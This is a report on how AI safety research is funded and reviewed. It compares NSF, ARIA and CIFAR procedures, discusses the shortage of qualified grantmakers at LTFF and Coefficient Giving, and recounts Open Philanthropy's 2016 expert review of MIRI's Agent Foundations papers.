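The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has used a more traditional process. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, supported research on keeping machine learning systems safe in use. Under NSF's usual procedure, a programme officer recruits a panel of outside scientists to advise on proposals. The officer considers the panel's ratings and comments, along with matters such as the balance of subjects, and recommends which proposals to fund. A more senior official then has to agree.

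NSF asks reviewers to judge intellectual merit (what the project could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (how it could benefit society). Neither criterion is specific to AI safety, so the wording of the call and the choice of panel members matter a great deal to a partner like Open Philanthropy, which wants to reduce particular risks.

Panel members must declare conflicts of interest and stay out of the discussion of any affected proposal. NSF doesn't tell applicants who reviewed their proposals, so they can't check how many of the reviewers had worked on AI safety. But it sends all applicants, including unsuccessful ones, the written reviews and a summary of the panel's discussion, with the names removed. AISI's first-stage applicants got no comparable feedback.

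ARIA gives one person much more control. Each programme director writes a thesis about an important problem, designs a programme to tackle it and chooses the projects, with advice from colleagues and outside experts. David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI around the idea that mathematical proofs could give strong guarantees about how an AI system will behave. A team that considered such guarantees impossible would have been a poor fit, even if its research was sound.

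Applicants to ARIA therefore know whose opinion matters most and can read what that person believes, but they know less about the outside experts who may advise on their proposals. ARIA publishes the projects it funds, but Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from most British public bodies. AISI is part of a government department covered by the Act, so a rejected applicant could ask for the records, although officials can withhold some of them. Parliament accepted less scrutiny of ARIA so that its directors could move quickly and take risks, which makes it more like a philanthropic funder than like the NSF.

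### A named council in Canada

CIFAR, a charity with federal and provincial support, runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, CIFAR said that the programme's Research Council and external experts would evaluate proposals. It had already published the council's membership, which makes its reviewers easier to identify.

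*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists 11 members, including the co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis. Most of the academics are computer scientists. Others hold senior posts at Canada's three national AI institutes, the National Research Council or CIFAR itself. Régis is a law professor and Geoffrey Rockwell works in philosophy and media studies, but few of the others seem to specialize in the subjects the 2025 call was meant to attract. The external experts, whom CIFAR didn't name in the call, may have filled that gap.

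CIFAR also published the weight of each criterion: 35% for potential societal impact, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for the applicants' research excellence and the project's feasibility, and 10% for the mix of disciplines on the team. If reviewers add up the weighted scores, a team that gets half marks for research excellence loses only 7.5 points out of 100 and can make them up on other criteria. At AISI, the same weakness could end an application if a sponsor thought the team fell below the required standard.

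Applicants can use the weights to decide where to put their effort, but the weights don't make the scores objective. Reviewers have to predict the impact of research that nobody has done yet, and this prediction carries the greatest weight. Two reviewers who disagree about it can give very different totals even if they agree about everything else.

CIFAR asked every applicant for a project description of up to seven pages, without first asking for an expression of interest. Reviewers therefore had a full plan to read before they rejected anyone, but applicants who had little chance had to do more work. The call closed on 14 November 2025, and CIFAR expected to decide in January. It planned to fund up to six projects, each for up to C$70,000 a year for at most two years, but chose eight, as Davidson (2026) reported in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

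Publishing reviewers' names lets outsiders notice overlaps between advisers and grant recipients. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten earlier grants of C$100,000 each, one of which went to Sheila McIlraith, a member of the Research Council. Brooks doesn't say who reviewed the proposals in that round or whether McIlraith withdrew from any discussions, so the overlap is not evidence of favouritism. The council and all ten projects each included at least one holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research position that CIFAR awards. In a country with few senior AI safety researchers, a funder would find it hard to keep advisers and recipients entirely separate.

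CIFAR's programme also defines the problem differently from some private funders. Its co-directors planned to focus at first on current and emerging risks instead of the possible longer-term threat to human survival, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). CIFAR's reviewers could therefore find a proposal less relevant even if Coefficient Giving's staff considered it urgent, whatever its technical quality.

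### What public accountability adds and costs

A public funder has to show that it treated applicants equally, which limited how much AISI's staff could help people before they applied. When a researcher emailed a question about the Alignment Project, AISI removed any details of the researcher's own project and published a general answer. Sponsors could discuss an idea properly only after shortlisting it. Jake Mendel had no such restriction at Open Philanthropy when he encouraged Jason Gross to attempt a much larger project. AISI's method is fairer to people who don't know anyone at the funder, but it gives staff less chance to rescue a good idea from a weak EOI.

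Government funders also run checks that have little to do with the quality of the research. AISI verified each organisation's legal registration, assessed its finances and looked for signs of fraud. Some organisations that sell goods or services also had to stay under a limit on earlier public subsidies. AISI normally paid grants monthly in arrears, once the recipient had reported on milestones, and the agreement ended if a researcher moved to another university. A university finance office can handle these terms, but they would be much harder for the individual researchers whom LTFF used to support. AISI did accept applications from independent researchers, and it offered to match some of them with an organisation that could manage the grant.

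CIFAR also has formal rules for reviewers. *Use of Generative AI in the Review of Applications* bans them from using publicly available online tools to evaluate applications, because the tools may store an applicant's unpublished ideas. Pasting a proposal into a public chatbot would breach CIFAR's code of conduct. Applicants may use generative AI to write their proposals, so reviewers could have to read more text without the same help.

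Much of this accountability concerns money and procedure. Canada's federal government, for example, records its contribution to CIFAR in a public database, *Grants and Contributions*, which lists the recipient, the programme and its purpose. Anyone can use such records to see where the money went, but they would need the reviews to assess how well the experts judged the proposals. NSF applicants can read their own reviews and decide whether the criticism is sound. An applicant rejected at AISI's first stage, however, knows the five criteria but not which of them her proposal failed.

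## Why are qualified reviewers scarce?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, asked Effective Altruism Forum readers to apply for grantmaking jobs. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but most of this money is held up because only "a tiny number" of advisors can find and check projects. He thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. When Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, he said, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

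The $30 million figure is easy to believe. MATS puts the technical safety team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025, and the team had three grant investigators that November, or about $50 million each. But a large sum doesn't necessarily mean a lot of reviewing. Renewing a $5 million grant to a well-known organisation may take less technical reading than choosing among fifty applicants who want $100,000 each. It's also unclear how much money is available for grants. When announcing the same hiring round, Coefficient Giving expected to allocate around $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined, while Muehlhauser gave roughly that figure for AI grants from its main donor alone.

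Muehlhauser also mentioned an RFP that Coefficient Giving had to close so that staff could do other work. This was almost certainly the call for AI governance proposals, which opened when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. It closed on 25 January 2026, nine months after the call for technical safety research, and the funder explained that it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field. The best-known call closed because of the shortage was therefore for work on policy, law and strategy, with technical governance as one of its six subjects. Staff closed it because they preferred to create projects, and nothing in their explanation suggests that they had trouble understanding the applications.

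Even before it closed, staff tried to save reviewers' time. They asked applicants to spend no more than an hour on the first form and rarely gave feedback on it. When judging whether a project was good value, they counted the hours evaluators would spend on it against it. They also preferred that applicants who needed less than $200,000 a year try other funders first. For many years LTFF was an obvious one to try, but it also had difficulty finding people to read applications.

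### Applications and hours at LTFF

LTFF received about four times as many applications in the year to March 2023 as in 2020. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give monthly averages for part of this period in their report on the fund's grants, *April 2023*. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues later reported on the eleven months to March 2024.

| Period | Applications | Average per month | Grants approved |
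|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 18 | 34 |
| July to December 2021 | not given | 35 | not given |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | about 70 | 263 |
| Early 2023 | not given | 90 | not given |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 75 | 159 |

The number of applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had stopped growing by 2024, but the fund was rejecting a larger share of them. It approved 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19% over the next eleven months. Reviewers now read about five applications for every one they funded, up from fewer than three. The approval rate fell mainly because LTFF was short of money. It had raised its standard when funding fell, and in mid-2023 it put on hold about 40% of the grants that still met the new standard. A fund can evidently be short of both reviewers and money, so it is hard to tell from its output alone which shortage is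 limiting it.

Most managers worked between three and ten hours a week for the fund. If all nine managers serving in mid-2023 kept to that range, they had between 27 and 90 hours a week for about 17 new applications, or roughly one and a half to five hours each. Habryka's estimate of 1.5 full-time staff gives about three and a half hours each. That time had to cover reading, calls, references and correspondence. A manager assessing the deception probe application could perhaps read it and the closest earlier paper, then speak to the applicant, but would have little time left to work out whether the probe was only detecting an instruction to lie.

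Since most applications had only one reader besides the chair, the chair's time was also scarce. Bergal found that she had to spend longer on each application when the manager handling it had less experience. High turnover therefore added to her work. Between June 2020 and mid-2023, two established managers left, and three others (Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan) joined as permanent managers and then left too. Most of the departing managers wanted to prioritize their other work.

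One of LTFF's reforms made the problem worse. In 2021 Bergal replaced three annual rounds with rolling applications, so that people could apply whenever they needed money. She thought this brought in good projects that other funders missed, but managers with full-time jobs elsewhere now had to track dozens of separate deadlines. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the field, collapsed in November 2022, and more people applied to the fund. A year later the median wait for a reply was 28 days, and some applicants waited far longer.

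The fund went back to fixed rounds. Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024), in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, described this as a trial and hoped it would make better use of "our limited evaluator attention". Applicants in a hurry could still use a fast track with a higher standard.

### What reviewing costs a researcher

The people best able to judge a technical proposal could usually be doing technical research themselves. LTFF had particular trouble hiring managers who knew technical alignment, mostly because such people wanted to concentrate on their own work. Bergal doubted that someone doing good research should also take on grant reviews, and admitted that this doubt made her a poor recruiter.

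Others think more researchers should switch to grantmaking. Sophie Kim, replying to Muehlhauser, argued that a few research projects produce most of the field's value, so many researchers would do more good by directing tens of millions of dollars than by writing another paper. This may be true of an average researcher with excellent judgement about other people's work. It's less persuasive for the few researchers whose own projects produce most of that value, and funders would most like to ask them.

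Reviewing grant proposals takes little of the field's total time, but the requests fall on a few specialists. Even if all of LTFF's 1.5 full-time equivalents (FTEs) had come out of AI safety work, they would have been less than half a percent of the 400 people McAleese counted for 2022. Agent foundations, however, had eight FTEs in his 2025 table, so one person leaving to review proposals full-time would remove an eighth of the area's research. Machine learning conferences and journals also ask the same researchers for reviews, usually unpaid.

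A researcher who spends two years as a grantmaker also has few publications to show for it, and outsiders seldom learn who was behind a good grant. Julian Hazell, who worked on Muehlhauser's team until early 2026, warns that grantmakers need to know a little about many subjects, and that someone who wants to spend six months on one question probably won't enjoy the job. But people who enjoy studying one question for that long are often the ones who could judge a difficult proposal.

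Part-time reviewing avoids some of these sacrifices. Habryka has said that many people will advise a funder or work for one about ten hours a week, but very few qualified people want to do it full-time. The funder has to assess a part-timer's judgement as carefully as a full-time employee's but gets about a quarter of the hours, and part-timers tend to leave sooner. Habryka also found it hard to offer competitive salaries, because people in the charity world are quick to suspect self-dealing.

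Part-timers are also hard to hold to a schedule. At LTFF they had no formal manager, and Bergal found she couldn't count on people to work regular hours or remember deadlines. *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, from EA Funds' current leadership, describes the need for full-time leaders as "very obvious", while praising part-time managers for their expertise and their contacts in the field.

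LTFF tried to find a full-time chair in 2023. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023) offered a salary of $120,000 to $240,000 and planned interviews and paid trial tasks for about 30 candidates. The fund wanted someone with a fairly deep understanding of alignment or another emerging science, such as three years of research experience, and the ability to raise money, manage colleagues and settle disputes. By the time it reported on its grants to March 2024, the fund was no longer considering applications, and its chair was Parikh, who had been running EA Funds all along. In December 2025, a reader was still asking whether the fund had decided not to hire anyone.

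Hiring junior staff helps only up to a point. According to Muehlhauser, four of his team's grantmakers joined straight from university, or during or soon after graduate school, and all of them directed large sums within eighteen months. But he can take on only so many beginners before he needs more experienced people to manage them. Hazell thinks these senior people are much harder to find, and that funders have good reason to be cautious with beginners. A busy grantmaking manager can't easily check a junior colleague's investigation without repeating much of it, whereas a research manager can read a junior colleague's paper before publication. It may also take years to find out that a grant was bad.

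Funders may also be overlooking people who could review proposals. One former LTFF manager thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a group, and that full-time staff with less expertise could do the job well with more training and support. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post claimed that the four young grantmakers Muehlhauser mentioned had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. If so, their success is weak evidence of how many other graduates could do the same work, because few others have had the opportunity.

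### Is the shortage real?

More than 1,500 people applied in the 2026 hiring round, according to a rejection email that an applicant posted under Muehlhauser's announcement. Coefficient Giving had advertised a little over ten jobs and had extended the deadline to attract more applications. Several commenters concluded that the shortage was imaginary, or that the funder had created it by being too selective. One asked why the funder didn't just hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that many rounds ended with too few candidates above its standard. He added that managers had little time to spare for a weaker recruit.

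Muehlhauser's reply is reasonable, but it makes the shortage depend on a standard that outsiders can't examine. He said he had several reasons for the standard but gave only the one about managers. If each missing grantmaker really leaves $30 million unspent for a year, a somewhat weaker candidate could waste some of the money and still be worth hiring. One commenter made roughly this point, and another suggested hiring more managers. The best defence of a high standard is that a poor grantmaker can do worse than waste money, such as by funding work that speeds up dangerous capabilities or giving an unreliable organisation credibility.

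Marcus Abramovitch, the forum contributor who extended McAleese's trend to about 1,400 FTEs, questioned the claim. He divided that number by about 50 full-time grantmakers to get 28 people per grantmaker. Many of those people work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after, and some of those will only need a quick renewal.

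Both of Hazell's numbers are uncertain. He spent about twenty minutes estimating that there were 30 to 60 grantmakers, which would mean 23 to 47 people in the field for each one. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who thought 1,400 people was too low also objected to the ratio, arguing that a funder should count the people who could be working in AI safety if somebody paid them. The same grantmaker said that renewals often involve more than approval. For example, one colleague had worked closely with a grantee, Heron AI Security, on a shortlist of urgent security problems. Another commenter pointed out that grants to individuals take far more of a grantmaker's time per person funded than grants to organisations.

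Abramovitch didn't find this convincing. He said that if there were as many grantmakers as researchers, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do research instead, so the ratio must matter. He also argued that when a field has plenty of money and too few good projects, it may be sensible for grantmakers to start projects themselves. This is a better argument than the ratio, because reviewers can be overworked even when the ratio is low. They also have to read the rejected applications, and people who never get a grant aren't counted among the 28. At LTFF's 2023–24 acceptance rate, a count of the people it funded would leave out four out of five applicants.

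Scott Alexander, a blogger who has been a temporary recommender for SFF, also challenged Muehlhauser by naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including MATS and METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models. SFF takes on recommenders for a month or two, often without many years of AI safety experience, and they direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

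Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations, but he gave several reasons why a good one might lack money. It might be trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its next project might be worthwhile but fall below the funder's standard. It might also have found a use for more money since its last grant, or be waiting for a grantmaker with time to review it. A commenter added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser said that in some other cases he had private information about SFF's grantees that made him less optimistic, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time would have chosen differently.

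He then said that most of the new staff on his team would probably work on strategy and creating projects, which takes much longer than responding to applications. As far as he knew, nearly all of SFF's grants were responses to applications. This largely answers Alexander's dilemma, since temporary recommenders can be good at supporting established organisations without being able to design new ones. But it also implies that a funder can find reviewers fairly easily if the main task is to give more money to organisations the field already knows and trusts.

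A commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly, since from the outside its grantmakers seemed to spend a lot of time forming detailed views of each one. Muehlhauser didn't reply, but Hazell answered that AI safety funders were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression.

Faster decisions make sense for small grants to people with good records, where a mistake costs little. In 2023–24, for example, LTFF gave a researcher $1,500 for computing, and he published a paper and a benchmark. Faster decisions make less sense for a $2 million project whose method may not work. Cutting the investigation from forty hours to ten doesn't help much if nobody involved can recognise the flaw, which an expert might have noticed in one hour. Legal checks and payments, which don't depend on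 judgement, take about as long for a small grant as for a large one, so a funder that approved many more small grants would also need more operations staff.

### Finding projects and judging them

Muehlhauser's new recruits would mostly look for missing projects and for people to lead them. Judging whether a proposed technical plan will work is a different job, and a funder can be short of people for one job but not the other. The 2026 debate was almost entirely about the people who create projects. Hazell did see apparently good proposals fail or wait because nobody had time to investigate them, but he was describing a governance team.

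Coefficient Giving's rejection email fits this reading. It said the strongest applicants had previous experience of AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed promising projects, and reasoned clearly about uncertainty in a short exercise. Someone could do all of this without being able to find a mistake in an interpretability experiment. The email went to applicants for general roles as well as grantmaking jobs, and specialists may have faced other tests later. But the number of applicants is very weak evidence of how many could review a technical proposal.

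Better evidence of a technical shortage comes from LTFF managers who admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge some of the work. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who uses the mathematics of learning to study alignment, although he had engaged relatively little with the central part of her work. He found it very technical and couldn't find anyone to explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. According to Bergal and colleagues, he relied on good references and the understanding she had shown in online discussions. Other researchers evidently thought well of her work, but the fund still lacked a reviewer who understood it and could explain it to him.

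Zhang had a similar difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. He had ranked the work of independent researchers whom LTFF supported with Anthropic's among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety strongly disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic's results were solid enough for others to build on. According to Zhang and colleagues, he found the objection plausible but said he lacked the expertise to settle it. On a biosecurity grant, he consulted an academic and checked the academic's reasoning with another researcher. Both were favourable, but he deferred to them more than he would have liked.

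These are only a few cases from two reports that cover more than 450 grants, and the managers chose which grants to explain in detail. Zhang and Habryka were also unusually frank, so other funders may have the same problem without mentioning it. Coefficient Giving gave a small hint of it in its governance call, warning that replies could take longer when staff needed outside advisors "who have limited bandwidth". Mendel said more directly that his team, which funds much of the field's technical research, may lack the expertise to recognise good proposals in some areas.

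Other funders see different shortages. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh doubts that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He would rather improve the field's ability to notice and act on important ideas that others underrate. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin argues that the field lacks organisations that can hire people and run projects, and that small early grants would encourage more people to start them. Each diagnosis suits the person making it, since Muehlhauser was hiring grantmakers, Parikh was stepping back from LTFF and Lundin was raising money for new organisations. They could all be partly right, but none has published figures for comparing the shortages.

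Aaron Scher, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, asked for evidence that creating projects works before he would accept that funders need many more people to do it. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" but gives no numbers. If the approach works, it will also increase the demand for technical reviewers. A founder whom a grantmaker recruits to build better monitoring for AI systems will soon need somebody to check the plan, and later the results. The grantmaker who proposed the idea is a poor choice of reviewer, for the same reason that AISI kept its sponsors out of the judging. Hiring a monitoring researcher to create such projects also leaves one fewer outside expert to review them.

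## What happened when twelve experts reviewed one institute's research in 2016?

When Habryka couldn't find anyone to explain Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics to him, he relied on references. Open Philanthropy faced a larger version of this problem in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give an institute that did similar work, but it had the time and money to ask twelve experts to read the institute's research. It later published most of their reviews of the finished papers, and the institute published a reply, which probably makes this the best-documented expert review in AI safety.

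The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that was among the first organisations to describe the alignment problem in detail. It began in 2000 and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, aimed to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone could ensure the safety of an AI system much smarter than people without understanding, in principle, how it reasons.

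Much of the work that Open Philanthropy reviewed dealt with logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Under that assumption, the probability that some extremely distant digit of pi is 7 can only be 0 or 1, because mathematics already determines the digit. Someone who can't calculate it would sensibly say one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that allowed this answer but still obeyed basic rules, such as making the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

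### Choosing the papers and the readers

Open Philanthropy reports that MIRI considered the five papers and results under review to be among its best, but Open Philanthropy's requests had narrowed the choice. It asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another recruit might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its advisors. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had submitted another paper, about players in a game who must predict opponents who are predicting them. He expected it to impress reviewers more than the papers they read, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

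Four of the five pieces existed in writing:

- The self-checking paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, used a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. It showed how a program could reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, and so on to a chosen depth. An AI system might need to reason like this before installing a new version of itself.
- The coherence paper gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which gradually comes to respect the logical relations between them.
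- The delay paper dealt with making predictions when the right answers arrive after longer and longer delays, as they would if each answer required a longer computation.
- Kosoy's paper was an unfinished draft.

The fifth was a result called logical induction. MIRI thought it was more impressive than its older work, but had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. No external reviewer saw it. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, who each wrote a review.

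The other three advisors were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Two of the four advisors reviewed each written paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. By its account, two of them read each paper except the self-checking one, for which it found only one person with the right background. That makes seven external reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference.

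External reviewers judged whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how far they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisors judged how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, and whether that agenda would reduce the risks from AI. This division was sensible because a logician can check a proof without having an opinion about AI.

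Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, partly in conversations with MIRI's staff. Then he, two colleagues and the advisors met for a day to discuss their views. If all seven attended for eight hours, the meeting took 56 person-hours. Together with Dewey's 100 hours, that is more than 150 hours, not counting the reviews. An LTFF manager, by comparison, might have a few hours for an application.

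### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy reports that both groups found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The self-checking paper was a notable exception, and Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. After discussing the work with the advisors, staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time.

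Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called this comparison "bemusingly unfair". He knew the mathematics PhD students at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI had matched some of the most talented of them, but he thought the wording implied a much lower standard. He also thought that stating a vague problem in technical terms could be the hard part, even if the solution was then easy. Steinhardt replied that he and at least some other reviewers cared a lot about this kind of theory-building, and pointed to reviews that had asked whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems it wanted to solve. Cotton-Barratt accepted the point, but was still more willing than Open Philanthropy to assume that MIRI was doing something valuable and explaining it badly.

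It's hard to know how harsh the verdict was, because Open Philanthropy doesn't report reviewing another AI safety group's papers the same way. These reviewers might have been unimpressed by anyone's early work in a new area.

The advisors also had doubts about the agenda itself. They generally didn't believe solving its problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if someone built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. AI companies have since built their most capable systems this way. That supports the advisors' assumption about the technology but doesn't settle whether MIRI's theory could help make such systems safe.

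Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. Staff felt they could justify any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million, and many of their reasons for giving something had little to do with the five pieces of research. They wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, hoped it would bring more researchers into the field, and thought MIRI deserved some payment for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. They were also unsure of their own technical assessment.

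### Reviewers of the same paper

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers, five from external reviewers and four from advisors. Some of the advisors' reviews are missing because one of the four advisors did not give permission to publish.

The two external reviewers of the delay paper disagreed about whether the problem was new. One believed that no other paper had considered unbounded delays. The other listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and said that results in at least two of them already covered unbounded delays. The second reviewer evidently knew the literature better, but if Open Philanthropy had asked only the first, it would have thought that only MIRI had studied the question.

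They also disagreed about how hard the result was. The reviewer who listed the earlier work thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could reproduce it in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares later said MIRI finished its proof in less than a week.

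One of these reviewers identified specific gaps in the proof, while the other complained more generally that it lacked rigour. The advisor who read the paper called its technical quality reasonable but thought the proof needlessly complicated. All three concluded that the paper contributed little. If Open Philanthropy had asked only for an overall score, the three would probably have seemed to agree much more than they did.

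Reviewers of the coherence paper disagreed in similar ways. One external reviewer knew of nobody doing anything quite like it, while the other said several people were studying similar questions. The second reviewer thought the paper could be clearer, but an advisor found it significantly better written than the average conference paper they reviewed. Neither external reviewer was excited by the result, partly because the method would take impractically long to run.

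The disagreement about the self-checking paper was more about relevance. Its external reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisors also thought well of the work. One doubted that the logical obstacle it addressed would be a problem for practical AI systems, but still considered it about as promising as other AI safety proposals. The other rated it less promising than usual, expecting future systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

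Both advisors said they weren't well qualified to judge the paper's technical quality, and Open Philanthropy hadn't asked the external reviewer about its value for AI safety, so none of the three claimed to be able to judge both. Open Philanthropy could settle the argument about earlier work on delays by looking up the papers, but it couldn't find out by reading what kind of AI people would eventually build.

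### What MIRI expected reviewers to say

Before the external reviews began, Nick Beckstead, the grant's main investigator, asked Soares to predict them. Soares published his predictions with his reply to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The table shows how likely he thought each reaction from external reviewers was, beside what they wrote.

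| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | External reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | 25% | 65% | 10% | One reviewer, very favourable |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Not published; reviews "very mixed" overall |
| Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither impressed |
| Delay | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both largely negative |

Soares predicted the general mood correctly, but gave only a 10% chance to the kind of praise the self-checking paper received. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delay paper's result incorrect. One reviewer said the proof failed to establish the result, but expected that MIRI could repair it. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

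Soares also correctly predicted complaints that the delay paper ignored standard simplifications. One reviewer wondered why MIRI hadn't used a well-known algorithm that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. He answered that the paper already contained an example on which that algorithm fails. The reviewer knew the surrounding literature very well but had apparently missed the example, or MIRI hadn't made the point clearly enough.

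In other replies, Soares accepted a criticism but rejected the standard behind it. When reviewers objected that the method in the coherence paper was far too slow to use, he said that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. The existing theories of ideal learning can't be computed at all, so he considered even an extremely slow method progress. He agreed with nearly everything in one of the harshest external reviews, because he had never thought the delay paper very significant on its own. He found it interesting because it was hard to combine with the coherence paper, and working on that problem had led MIRI to logical induction.

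Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had warned Open Philanthropy about a related problem before the reviews. He expected the most useful ideas in AI safety to be simple, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If he was right, asking how quickly a graduate student could derive a result might lead reviewers to undervalue the best work. But many unimportant ideas are simple too, and a funder needs some way to tell which simple ideas matter.

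MIRI had also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from their reviews. Soares gave an 80% chance that an external reviewer would find the coherence paper bad or "meh". If the chance would have been 95% for a worthless paper, and staff initially thought the paper equally likely to be valuable or worthless, an unfavorable review should have lowered their confidence that it was valuable only from 50% to about 46%.

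But the 80% was Soares's own estimate, and he had a stake in the outcome. An applicant who can explain away bad reviews in advance is hard to assess. The praise for the self-checking paper also shows that at least one outside expert could appreciate MIRI's work without long conversations with its staff.

### Would the reviewers have changed their minds?

Soares was surprised by how much weight Open Philanthropy gave to the advisors' reviews of these papers. He thought staff had taken his warning to apply only to the external reviewers. He had meant that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's progress, and that the advisors would also need to discuss technical details with MIRI to see why it valued them. He said his reaction surprised Open Philanthropy's staff just as much. He accepted much of the blame, saying he should have spent more time explaining his views from the start.

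The reviews partly support the idea that the advisors lacked context. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisor who reviewed the delay paper had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and added another reason after talking to other reviewers. Another advisor thought it very possible that they had misjudged the coherence paper because they hadn't understood it. Dewey had worked with MIRI before, but when he wrote down midway through the review what he had learned, Soares found many misunderstandings.

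A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this defence was too easy. The commenter couldn't imagine a much fairer hearing, since two of the people involved had worked with MIRI and Dewey had spent 100 hours on its ideas. The commenter argued that if MIRI couldn't persuade Dewey, it had little hope of persuading the wider AI field, and that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI sound like a mystical tradition. The commenter also thought MIRI should have submitted its best papers by academic standards. Soares replied that MIRI had published only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas in the relevant fifteen months, and that Open Philanthropy's criteria had ruled some of them out. The commenter bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would not be more favourable, and lost when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017.

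That year Dewey also considered whether unfamiliarity or poor communication could explain the reviews. He thought this unlikely, because the reviewers had generally described MIRI's papers accurately and some had praised the self-checking paper. He placed most weight on the advisors, whose views he knew much better than those of the external reviewers. But he knew of a case where experts' lack of interest was misleading. He believed MIRI had made a significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making, mainly because a few philosophers who had seriously studied the work thought so, yet few others in the profession had taken it up. He estimated about a 10% chance that Agent Foundations work of this kind would be very helpful, and he considered that enough to justify funding some of it.

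Explanation alone probably couldn't have resolved all of the disagreement. Soares thought most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors' came from different answers to two questions: how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first. The advisors could have fully understood the coherence paper and still disagreed with him on both.

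Christiano had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisors and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others did. But people who find an idea promising are more likely to keep thinking about it, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. With only one such advisor, Open Philanthropy couldn't tell whether he became optimistic by learning more about the subjects or kept studying them because he was already optimistic.

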